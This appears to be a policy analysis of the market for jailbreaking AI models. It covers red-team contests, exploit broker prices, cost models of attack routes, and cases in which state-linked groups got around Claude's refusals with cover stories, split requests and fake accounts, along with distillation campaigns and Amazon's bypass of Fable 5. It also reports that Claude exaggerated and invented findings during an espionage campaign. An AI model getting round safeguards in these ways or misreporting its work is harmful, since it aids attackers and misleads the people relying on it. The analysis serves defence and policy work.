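Gray Swan, which ran the public competition with UK AISI, helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, anyone can compete for prizes on its public platform, and Gray Swan may invite the best performers to work on tests for clients. Its October contest offered $300,000, funded by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants had to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would read, such as web pages. Gray Swan also runs private contests for vetted people who sign NDAs, sometimes using models without safeguards.

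Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The company's online community has about 15,000 members, and he said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep people involved. This suggests skilled jailbreakers are becoming scarcer, and perhaps more expensive.

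However, the top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson also thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become "pretty competent" without years of experience. An attacker who can't hire a proven jailbreaker might therefore train a novice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram already teaches its members jailbreaking. A competent beginner could probably break a weakly defended model but would be much less likely to break one protected by the best classifiers.

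According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), companies can generally buy tests that imitate attackers at OC3, the level of a criminal syndicate, and some at OC4, the level of a standard operation by a leading state. These tests are often expensive. No commercial service can fully imitate OC5, the top operations of the most capable states.

Gekker and colleagues considered how well AI companies protect their model weights and research from theft and sabotage, so the limits may differ for jailbreaks. A theft at OC5 might involve spies, hacked suppliers and physical break-ins, while a jailbreaker may need only an account and a good method.

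Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers and governments. The paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check for this kind of bias. A seller has little reason to invent a limit on its own services, so the finding about OC5 is fairly credible. Irregular has more to gain from the recommendation that follows, to define and pay for much harder tests.

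Gekker and colleagues suggest giving red teams some of the advantages a leading state would have, such as insider credentials and full knowledge of the system. UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards already did this in part. Extra access can replace some of the time a stronger attacker would spend getting in, but it can't give the red team techniques that only the attacker knows.

If a developer can hire a team with the skills of an OC3 attacker, those skills are for sale, at least to lawful customers. That only partly supports premise 2, that attackers can buy jailbreaking skill. A malicious customer would have to deceive a firm that normally works with the system owner's permission, or approach its staff privately.

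### What exploit brokers offer

Exploit brokers buy secret ways to break into software and resell them, often to governments. The most valuable ones rely on zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so can't fix. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compares the price list of Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, with prizes at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest that TrendAI runs. The contest's organizers report each flaw to the software's maker, while a broker's customers want it to stay secret.

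| Target | Crowdfense's offer | Contest prize |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, with no action by the victim | $5 million to $7 million | $150,000 to $250,000 |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | $1.5 million | $85,000 to $200,000 |
| Cisco or Fortinet firewall | $100,000 | Not in the contest |
| Home router | $50,000 | $3,000 to $25,000 |

TrendAI estimates that the broker pays 20 to 40 times the contest prize for a phone exploit but only two to five times the prize for a home router exploit. If the same multiples applied to OpenAI's $50,000 bounty, a secret biology jailbreak would cost $100,000 to $250,000 at the router multiple and $1 million to $2 million at the phone multiple. An OC3 attacker with $1 million could easily afford any price in the first range but only the lowest price in the second.

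These multiples depend on the choice of lawful price. Apple now offers $2 million, before bonuses, for the kind of exploit that spyware companies use (Schneier, 2025, *Apple's Bug Bounty Program*). Crowdfense's top iPhone offer is only about three times that. At that multiple, OpenAI's bounty would imply a private price of around $150,000. None of the price lists that TrendAI compiled includes jailbreaks of AI models, so all of these figures are guesses by analogy.

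Offers for phone exploits have risen steeply. Crowdfense's highest offer rose from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. The news site Red Hot Cyber attributes the general increase partly to growing demand and partly to better security, which makes devices harder to hack. Jailbreak prices could also rise as safeguards improve. But Pesoli and colleagues note that prices can fall when there is too much supply, and AI tools may make some kinds of flaw much easier to find.

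### What buyers have actually paid

A broker's published offer can be an advertisement. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, raised its top offer for phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million, SecurityWeek reports. Peter Williams stole at least eight exploits from his employer, the US defense contractor L3Harris, and sold them to Operation Zero. He was sentenced to more than seven years in prison, and the US Treasury sanctioned the broker in February 2026, according to the security company Aviatrix.

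Investigators traced $1.3 million in cryptocurrency between Williams and Operation Zero, according to another security company, Rescana. That is about $160,000 for each exploit, less than 1% of the top offer. The stolen exploits may not have been for phones, and investigators may have missed some payments. Williams was also selling work that L3Harris had paid for, so he could profit at almost any price. So would an insider at an AI developer or a red-teaming firm who sold a jailbreak that colleagues had found.

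Published price lists can also be too low. One firm told RAND that its prices were three to five times those listed by Zerodium, then a leading broker, according to notes by blkstone (2017), in *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights*.

Better evidence comes from courts, leaks and governments' own disclosures. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks known prices by how well the evidence supports them. It includes a €960,000 invoice to Sudan from the Italian spyware company Hacking Team, revealed by a breach, and a total of $61 million that Mexico disclosed paying the Israeli company NSO Group. It also lists the $900,000 that the FBI paid the security firm Azimuth to open an iPhone belonging to one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. That payment is close to a pure purchase of skill, because the FBI needed only a single phone opened.

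NSO sold a continuing service. According to The Jerusalem Post, an NSO executive testified in a US trial that the standard price for European governments between 2018 and 2020 was $7 million to hack 15 devices at a time. Hacking phones in other countries cost another $1 million or $2 million. The standard price comes to about $467,000 per device, roughly half what Azimuth charged, and a customer who had finished with one target could switch to another. NSO could afford this because it spread the fixed cost of its exploits over many customers.

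Even the richest governments buy from such companies. The CIA and FBI paid NSO a total of $7.6 million, according to court records cited in The Times of Israel's *Israel’s NSO ordered to pay Meta $168 million*. The New York Times had earlier reported that the CIA funded a purchase by Djibouti. A poor state can therefore obtain a capability far beyond its own budget if a rich state pays for it.

All these buyers were governments or brokers that supply them. Unlike a government, a terrorist group can't sign a contract with a supplier or take one to court, so it would have to go through a middleman, as Williams did to reach his buyers, or rely on sellers who may cheat it.

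### How long a secret lasts

A secret exploit can stay useful for years. In 2017, RAND studied more than 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016. Their average life expectancy was 6.9 years, and the median time to build a working exploit was 22 days, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) reports that other people independently found about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical year.

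The data is old and came from a single anonymous research group, some of whose members had worked for governments. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* warns that such a small collection may not be typical. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures of software flaws doubled in 2026. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) proposes the name "half-day" for an exploit that is still secret but attacks software that AI models are heavily searching for flaws, and argues that buyers should expect such exploits to expire sooner.

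Jailbreaks of well-defended models probably stop working much sooner than either. A $7 million iPhone exploit that lasted 6.9 years would cost about $2,800 a day. At that rate, a jailbreak that the developer fixed after a week would be worth about $19,000, and one that lasted a month would be worth about $83,000. If the iPhone exploit lasted only a year and a half, the rate would be about $12,800 a day, and the week-long jailbreak would be worth about $89,000. These figures hold only if a day with a jailbreak is worth as much as a day inside an important person's phone, which is doubtful for most buyers.

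### Does a hosted model change the market?

A researcher can develop a phone exploit on their own phone, and the manufacturer may not learn of it until a buyer uses it. Someone working on a jailbreak for a hosted model has to send every attempt to the developer's servers. The developer can record the attempts, close the accounts and change the classifiers for all users at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update.

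This also makes jailbreaks awkward to trade. d'Antoine observes that customers generally can't inspect an exploit before buying it. A jailbreak seller could demonstrate it, but each demonstration would give the model's developer another chance to notice it. If the seller showed the customer the text, the customer could copy it without paying.

The WhatsApp case partly tests how much these advantages help, because Meta runs the servers and could change them whenever it found an attack. Meta argued in court that NSO kept breaking in even as Meta fixed flaws, according to The Record's *Jury orders NSO Group to pay $168 million to WhatsApp*. NSO executives admitted that the company continued after Meta sued, according to *Trial victory for Meta and WhatsApp in spyware case*, by Meta's lawyers at Davis Polk. The fixes no doubt raised NSO's costs, but the company had researchers to find new flaws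 and customers who paid for continued access.

AI developers can see more of the misuse than Meta could. NSO used WhatsApp to deliver an attack to someone's phone, and Meta couldn't see the spying that then took place there. A jailbreaker needs the AI model itself to do the harmful work, so the developer can examine both the requests and the answers.

A buyer who expected jailbreaks to be fixed frequently would want a team on retainer, similar to NSO's arrangement, rather than a single jailbreak. The five specialists would cost $780,000 for six months at $150 an hour, about a ninth of NSO's standard price, although lost accounts could add a great deal. Few buyers may need to spend that much, because someone who wants help with a weapon can use any model that gives good enough answers, whereas a government that wants to read a particular person's messages has to break into that person's phone.

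## Do governments and large companies need to break safeguards?

Governments and large companies can afford a team of jailbreakers more easily than anyone else, but they also have the most alternatives. They can run an open-weight model on their own computers, use a commercial model with weaker safeguards, apply for lawful access or try to steal a model. Premise 4 holds for them only if hiring jailbreakers is worth more than these alternatives.

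### A rule for comparing routes

An organization could compare its options by estimating the net value of each:

net value = (chance of success × value) − share of fixed cost − marginal cost − expected penalty

- The chance of success is the probability that the route provides the help the organization wants in time to use it.
- The value is what that help is worth compared with doing the work without AI. It is lower for a weaker model.
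- The share of fixed cost is the cost of setting up the route, divided by the number of projects that will use it.
- The marginal cost is what it costs to use the route for this project, including queries, computing and replacement accounts.
- The expected penalty is the chance that somebody catches the organization, multiplied by what that would cost it in fines, sanctions or lost secrecy.

Suppose a state-owned contractor has six months to find flaws in foreign software. With unrestricted use of the best protected model, its work would be worth $4 million more than without AI. A less protected commercial model would deliver 85% of that gain, and an open-weight model 70%. The contractor pays the costs of any route it tries, even if the route fails.

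| Route | Chance of success | Value | Share of fixed cost | Marginal cost | Expected penalty | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less protected commercial model | 85% | $3.4 million | $20,000 | $130,000 | $200,000 | $2.54 million |
| Open-weight model | 95% | $2.8 million | $50,000 | $150,000 | $0 | $2.46 million |
| Hired jailbreak team | 60% | $4 million | $780,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $1.22 million |
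| Lawful access under contract | 10% | $4 million | $50,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Theft of model weights | 10% | $4 million | $10 million | $500,000 | $1 million | −$11.1 million |

The $780,000 is the earlier estimate for five specialists, and the $10 million is the budget of an OC4 operation in RAND's ranking. The other figures are invented. On these numbers, the two easiest routes are each worth about twice as much as the hired team. The team would probably find a jailbreak, but hiring it would still be a poor use of money because the alternatives provide most of the same benefit for much less.

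### What reverses the ranking

The answer depends most on how far the best protected model leads the alternatives. The hired team becomes the best route if the less protected model delivers under 46% of the best model's value and the open-weight model under 37%. The lead may already be that large for some tasks, because a weaker model that can't complete a task may deliver none of the task's value, even if the two models score similarly on benchmarks. With the lead shown in the table, the team would need a 93% chance of success to match the other routes.

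The contractor could also combine routes. Once the less protected model is working, the jailbreaking team can add only the remaining 15% of the project's value, or $600,000. A 60% chance of that is worth $360,000, but the team costs $1.18 million, including the expected penalty. If the whole project were worth more than about $13 million, however, the same 15% would justify hiring the team. An actor with enough at stake might therefore hire jailbreakers as well. This is probably the best argument that premise 4 holds for rich attackers.

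Lawful access is nearly worthless to this contractor because the developer would almost certainly refuse the request. An agency with a 95% chance of approval would value the same route at $3.55 million, more than any other route. Anthropic has given this kind of access to a small number of trusted partners, who received Mythos 5 for defensive security work. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards.

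Lawful access comes with conditions, though. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" over concerns about autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration then designated the company a supply chain risk, a designation Anthropic is contesting in court. A government can use the law against a domestic developer whose terms it dislikes, an option no foreign government or private customer has.

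Stealing the weights makes sense only for an actor that can spread the cost over many projects. Suppose a state already has a spy inside the developer, which raises the chance of success to 60%, and spreads the fixed cost and the penalty over 50 projects. Theft would then be worth about $1.7 million per project, more than the hired team but still less than the two easiest routes. The weights could be worth more than this estimate, because a thief who runs the model privately also avoids the developer's monitoring.

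There is some evidence that people try this route. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). More recently, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to use an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says the criminal tried more than a dozen approaches and all of them failed.

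### A state campaign that needed only a cover story

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into computer networks. The company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a well-resourced, professionally coordinated operation against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

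The operators needed very little jailbreaking expertise. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses, and they divided the attack into small tasks that each looked routine. Nobody would need to pay a specialist $150 an hour for this, so the fixed cost in the rule, that of getting past the safeguards, was close to zero.

The group used its skill to build software that let Claude work with little supervision. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source software. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators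 had to check its claims.

The cover story worked long enough for the attackers to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually led to detection. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning its accounts. It also improved its cyber classifiers, so the case is weak evidence about how much skill a state would need to get past today's safeguards. The case does show that a capable state used the easiest method that worked, as the Defense Science Board would have predicted.

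### How state-linked users dealt with refusals in 2026

The state-linked users in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report mostly worked around refusals or made requests that didn't trigger them. One Iranian actor used free accounts to develop spyware aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the actor split the work into smaller pieces across later sessions. Claude also refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two other Iranian units, which Anthropic links to paramilitary and domestic security agencies, but fulfilled many of their requests for surveillance software.

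A Chinese-speaking group in Changsha, with at least two undergraduate members, gives some idea of what this help can be worth. The group used Claude models weaker than Fable to search security products and network appliances for unknown flaws around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. At a dozen a month, if half became exploits worth $100,000 each, the price the broker Crowdfense offers for a firewall exploit, six months of work would be worth $3.6 million. That is close to the $4 million in the invented example, although some of the value would come from the group's own skill.

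Some users combined a protected model with one they controlled. For example, a consultant who was probably working with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The consultant needed Claude only for the engineering. The platform runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account.

Biologists made similar choices. One researcher, who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers blocked the work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic thinks helped mainly with clerical work and basic study design. The researcher lost much of the benefit of using Claude by settling for weaker models, but Anthropic doesn't report any attempt to hire someone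 who could bypass the block on the stronger ones.

Another customer used the much stronger Opus 5 through a reseller. In about an hour, the model drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. A scientist with a plausible project may not need a jailbreak, even if the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these researchers intended harm.

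Anthropic also studied a broader group of attackers by analyzing 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones mainly in how well they orchestrate AI systems, and no longer in technical skill. If that is right, a government paying for AI misuse might get more from hiring a good software engineer than a good jailbreaker.

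### Companies accused of copying American models

OpenAI and Google have described large-scale abuse from outside the US, though much of it was aimed at the models themselves. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they were victims of distillation attacks, according to Lawfare. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and legitimate, but American developers prohibit competitors from doing it with their models. Google cited one attack with 100,000 queries to Gemini, and Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Microsoft researchers had already seen people allegedly connected to the Chinese company DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface in 2024, Just Security reports.

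Google has also warned about more direct attacks. It testified to the House Committee on Homeland Security in June 2026 that it had expected attackers to abuse the AI capabilities its own teams use to find and fix software flaws (Google, 2026).

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). They alleged that the campaigns had been running since late 2024. According to CyberScoop, the agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also said that operators used fake accounts and resellers to hide where requests came from, and switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one.

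The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese government's role. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that they described the campaigns as "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying that the government directed them. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for China's embassy, rejected the accusations and called them an intentional attack on the country's progress in AI. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. According to TechRadar, the embassy had also denied earlier accusations, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property.

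Anthropic's own figures for 2026 show how large these operations can be:

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 |
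| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check how it attributed the traffic. If the figures are roughly right, a company of this size could get enough queries and accounts to attack safeguards. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, more than four times as many as UK AISI needed for its automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers. When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to the second. Requests about weapons would trigger bans much faster than ordinary training questions, but a company that can replace thousands of accounts could probably keep going despite many bans.

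At least one of the companies did its own jailbreaking. Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning from users, partly because it is valuable for training other models. An unnamed lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract that reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, and the lab used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. The lab was well funded and tried to get past a safeguard, but that safeguard protected Anthropic's intellectual property and not the public from weapons. Anthropic doesn't suggest that the lab hired outside jailbreakers.

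Zhipu is the clearest test of the rule. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, it tried to get training data on cyber skills from Fable. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the quality of the data, and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because, according to Anthropic, they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Zhipu could presumably have paid for a jailbreak team, but it had alternatives that were good enough.

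A company that needs training data can use a slightly weaker model, since the data is still useful. A group that wants help with one very difficult attack might be less willing to accept a weaker model. Zhipu's choice would also have been harder if every leading developer had protected its models as well as Anthropic protected Fable.

Distillation may reduce the need for jailbreaks. The NSA argues that it lets Chinese models keep closing the gap with American ones at low cost, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Anthropic adds that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that the original model's safeguards don't carry over. However, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argues that the copies' abilities may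 not hold up as developers get better at blocking distillation. Jailbreaking the original models becomes more valuable as the copies fall further behind.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In the best-known case of a large company getting past a safeguard, Amazon researchers found a series of prompts that got Anthropic's Fable 5 to provide restricted information about cyberattacks. Anthropic had released the model to the public on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. By Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with senior US officials, Nolan reports. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. A source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model.

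On Friday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed controls after he refused. A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that officials gave the company 90 minutes to pull the model and had not told it of a national security threat before then.

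Anthropic received the order at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including US residents and Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) includes a log from a script run by the programmer Simon Willison, which recorded his access to Fable ending just before 10 p.m. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

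Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the company had seen the technique find only a few minor flaws, all already public, which other available models could find without any bypass. Anthropic complied with the order but argued that recalling models over such findings would halt new releases across the industry.

The restrictions lasted until June 30, though Anthropic regained permission to provide Mythos 5 to some US organizations on June 26. It restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1. By then it had reviewed Amazon's report in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same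 vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weakest.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extremely strong. The episode also led Anthropic to propose a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

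The two sides were partly arguing about different things. An administration official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's capability level. The official was describing what the underlying model could do if someone removed its safeguards entirely, while Anthropic was describing what Amazon's technique had actually unlocked. Under the route-choice rule, an attacker pays for what the technique unlocks. If a free or cheaper model gives the same answers, the bypass is worth almost nothing, even when the model behind it is the most capable in the world.

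The evidence favors Anthropic on the narrower question, although Anthropic ran the comparison itself and the government hasn't published its own evidence. Officials could still reasonably worry that the same technique, or a variation on it, would unlock something worse. Nobody could have ruled that out in the three days between the launch and the order.

### What Amazon's finding shows about large firms

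Within about two days of the public launch, Amazon's researchers found a gap in what Anthropic called its strongest safeguards ever. Anthropic, government institutes and private testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. This suggests that a large technology company's own staff can quickly find at least a narrow bypass.

Amazon's discovery of a narrow jailbreak doesn't show that the company could find a universal one, or how much work the narrow one took. Amazon said it doesn't share details of its discussions with governments, so the number of researchers and hours is unknown. Amazon is also one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, the program that gives selected organizations access to Mythos for defensive work, so its researchers may have known the model better than an outsider would.

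Amazon reported a flaw to the government and then helped Anthropic review the finding, rather than misusing the model. An attacker would have kept the technique secret and used it for as long as possible. In this case, the technique lasted less than three weeks, and the model was offline for most of that time.

The one report of actual misuse came from Semafor, which wrote that US officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. It was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations. Even if a state-linked group did use this jailbreak of a leading model, that wouldn't show that the group had paid anyone to find it.

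### Has a rich actor hired jailbreakers?

Some rich actors openly employ jailbreakers. The British government pays UK AISI's red team to break safeguards, the US government has testers at CAISI, and developers hire firms and pay bounties. These organizations and Amazon can jailbreak leading models, and they use that ability to help developers fix weaknesses. The ability to jailbreak a model is therefore poor evidence that an organization intends to cause harm.

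States that might want AI help with weapons often have their own experts. The Soviet biological weapons program employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A program like that would probably use an AI model more to speed up its work than to learn the basics. The speedup could be very valuable, but the program could get some of it by using a weaker model or by presenting each task as ordinary research.

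None of the public cases here shows a government or large company hiring jailbreakers to get harmful help from an AI model. The 2025 espionage group used a cover story, Zhipu moved to easier targets, and the lab that tested 12,000 techniques wanted training data. Other state-linked users split up their requests, settled for weaker models or used resellers to hide their locations.

But governments often pay contractors for a finished result, so a separate payment for jailbreaking might be hard to see. Anthropic thinks a contractor produced briefings on Chinese dissidents and activists for clients in the Chinese government, with Claude doing much of the analysis. A consultant probably built the surveillance platform in Mali, too. A customer who buys a whole surveillance system or hacking campaign also buys any skill the contractor has at getting past refusals, and may never know the job involved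 a jailbreak.

The public record also consists largely of people whom developers caught. Anthropic noticed the espionage group because of its sustained activity, and the chikungunya researchers because a classifier blocked their request. Developers would be less likely to notice a patient team with a jailbreak that evaded the classifiers. The cases are therefore good evidence that many well-funded actors don't bother to hire jailbreakers, but much weaker evidence that none do.

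## Which attackers do AI developers plan to stop?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy on severe risks from their models. In biology, all three start with attackers who have limited skill or resources. They also treat misuse separately from theft of a model's weights, so a company may plan for very different attackers in each case.

### Anthropic's three kinds of attacker

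Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. Anthropic's policy page, updated on December 2, still lists it as current (Anthropic, 2026). The policy matches levels of AI capability with protections. For each level, Anthropic gives its own plan and a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry. Three of the levels involve misuse.

| What the AI can do | Attackers Anthropic has in mind | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
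|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Keep protections at least as strong as today's | Argue convincingly that individuals and relatively small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | Make it unlikely that even well-resourced, well-staffed attackers can reliably jailbreak the model |
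| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Any user or team, including those backed by top-tier states | Improve internal red-teaming, monitoring and security | Meet the same high standard for all these users, and stop malicious insiders too |

For known weapons, Anthropic describes the attackers' scientific training but not their skill at jailbreaking. Its February 2026 Risk Report adds that these attackers have limited resources. The hypothetical team of five specialists is small, but it doesn't fit this description well because six months of its time costs $780,000.

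They fit better under novel weapons. In a footnote, Anthropic gives the example of a program with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading universities. Such a program could hire the five specialists and have most of its money left.

An AI reaches the novel weapons level when it lets this team do work that would otherwise require recruiting a world-leading specialist. Anthropic thinks there may be only hundreds of such specialists, so it treats their expertise as very hard to buy. Jailbreaking expertise seems easier to find, given that Gray Swan's online community alone has about 15,000 members. A team that can't recruit the weapons specialist might therefore hire a jailbreaker and use the model in the specialist's place.

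Anthropic has changed its description of this attacker several times. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs. It revised the novel weapons threshold again in May 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August report, objects that the new wording covers only replacing scarce experts and leaves out other ways a model could help.

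### The gap between the plan and the recommendation

For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously, but doesn't guarantee it. It makes no such prediction for novel weapons, where its plan only requires protections at least as strong as its current ones, which must be at least as robust as the original Constitutional Classifiers.

The one full human success against those classifiers took roughly $555,000 worth of expert time, so a team with several million dollars could probably pay for another, though this is very uncertain. If Anthropic met only the minimum in its plan, it might not stop the team described in its own threshold. Its newer classifiers may be much stronger, but the plan doesn't guarantee it.

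Anthropic attributes the gap to a collective action problem. If it paused to build better protections while less careful companies kept going, it argues, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, the company had instead committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time.

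This reasoning partly applies to jailbreaks. Stronger protection for one model may just send attackers to another, as Zhipu's switch away from Fable showed. But the reasoning applies much less when one company's model is far ahead, because attackers then have no equally good alternative.

Anthropic has committed that, if it is clearly in the lead, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This commitment covers only models that reach the threshold for automated AI research. A model far ahead in biology but below that threshold wouldn't trigger it, even though such a model could be exactly what a well-resourced weapons team wants.

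Anthropic can still choose to do more than it has promised. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company activated part of the policy in November. This was probably the part on automated research, since the same article covers criticism of Anthropic for racing toward AI that can build itself. On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

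### Preparing for state-backed jailbreakers

In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic says it may need to prevent misuse by attackers more sophisticated than its bounty program can simulate. As part of its plan for automated research, it set out to build a red-teaming method that would find more than all its bounty hunters combined. This could help it stay ahead of large, state-sponsored teams devoted to bypassing its safeguards.

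Anthropic says it finished this work in October 2026. It compared an automated system with bounty hunters on eight biology questions for each of three generations of classifiers. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

Beating bounty hunters is impressive, but it doesn't show that the defenses would stop a state. thezvi concludes from the August report that UK AISI had been much more successful at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. A state with a team as good as UK AISI's would be a harder opponent than the bounty hunters in this test. In the same roadmap, Anthropic says it can't promise any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers, because they keep adapting.

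### How Anthropic thinks an attacker would get a jailbreak

In the February report, Anthropic lists eight ways an attacker could get sustained help with a known weapon, one of which it redacted. It considers a publicly known universal jailbreak the most likely, and says it had learned of none since it introduced its classifiers in May 2025. The others include:

- finding a private jailbreak without outside help, which Anthropic calls plausible;
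- getting one from somebody else, for example on the black market, which it calls unlikely;
- misusing a trusted customer's exemption from the classifiers, which it calls unlikely but not implausible;
- stealing the model's weights, which it thinks would be very hard for most attackers.

Hiring a team to find a jailbreak is a middle option between finding one alone and buying a finished one. It requires less skill than the first and avoids most of the problems with the second, but the attacker has to trust the team not to report the jailbreak for a bounty.

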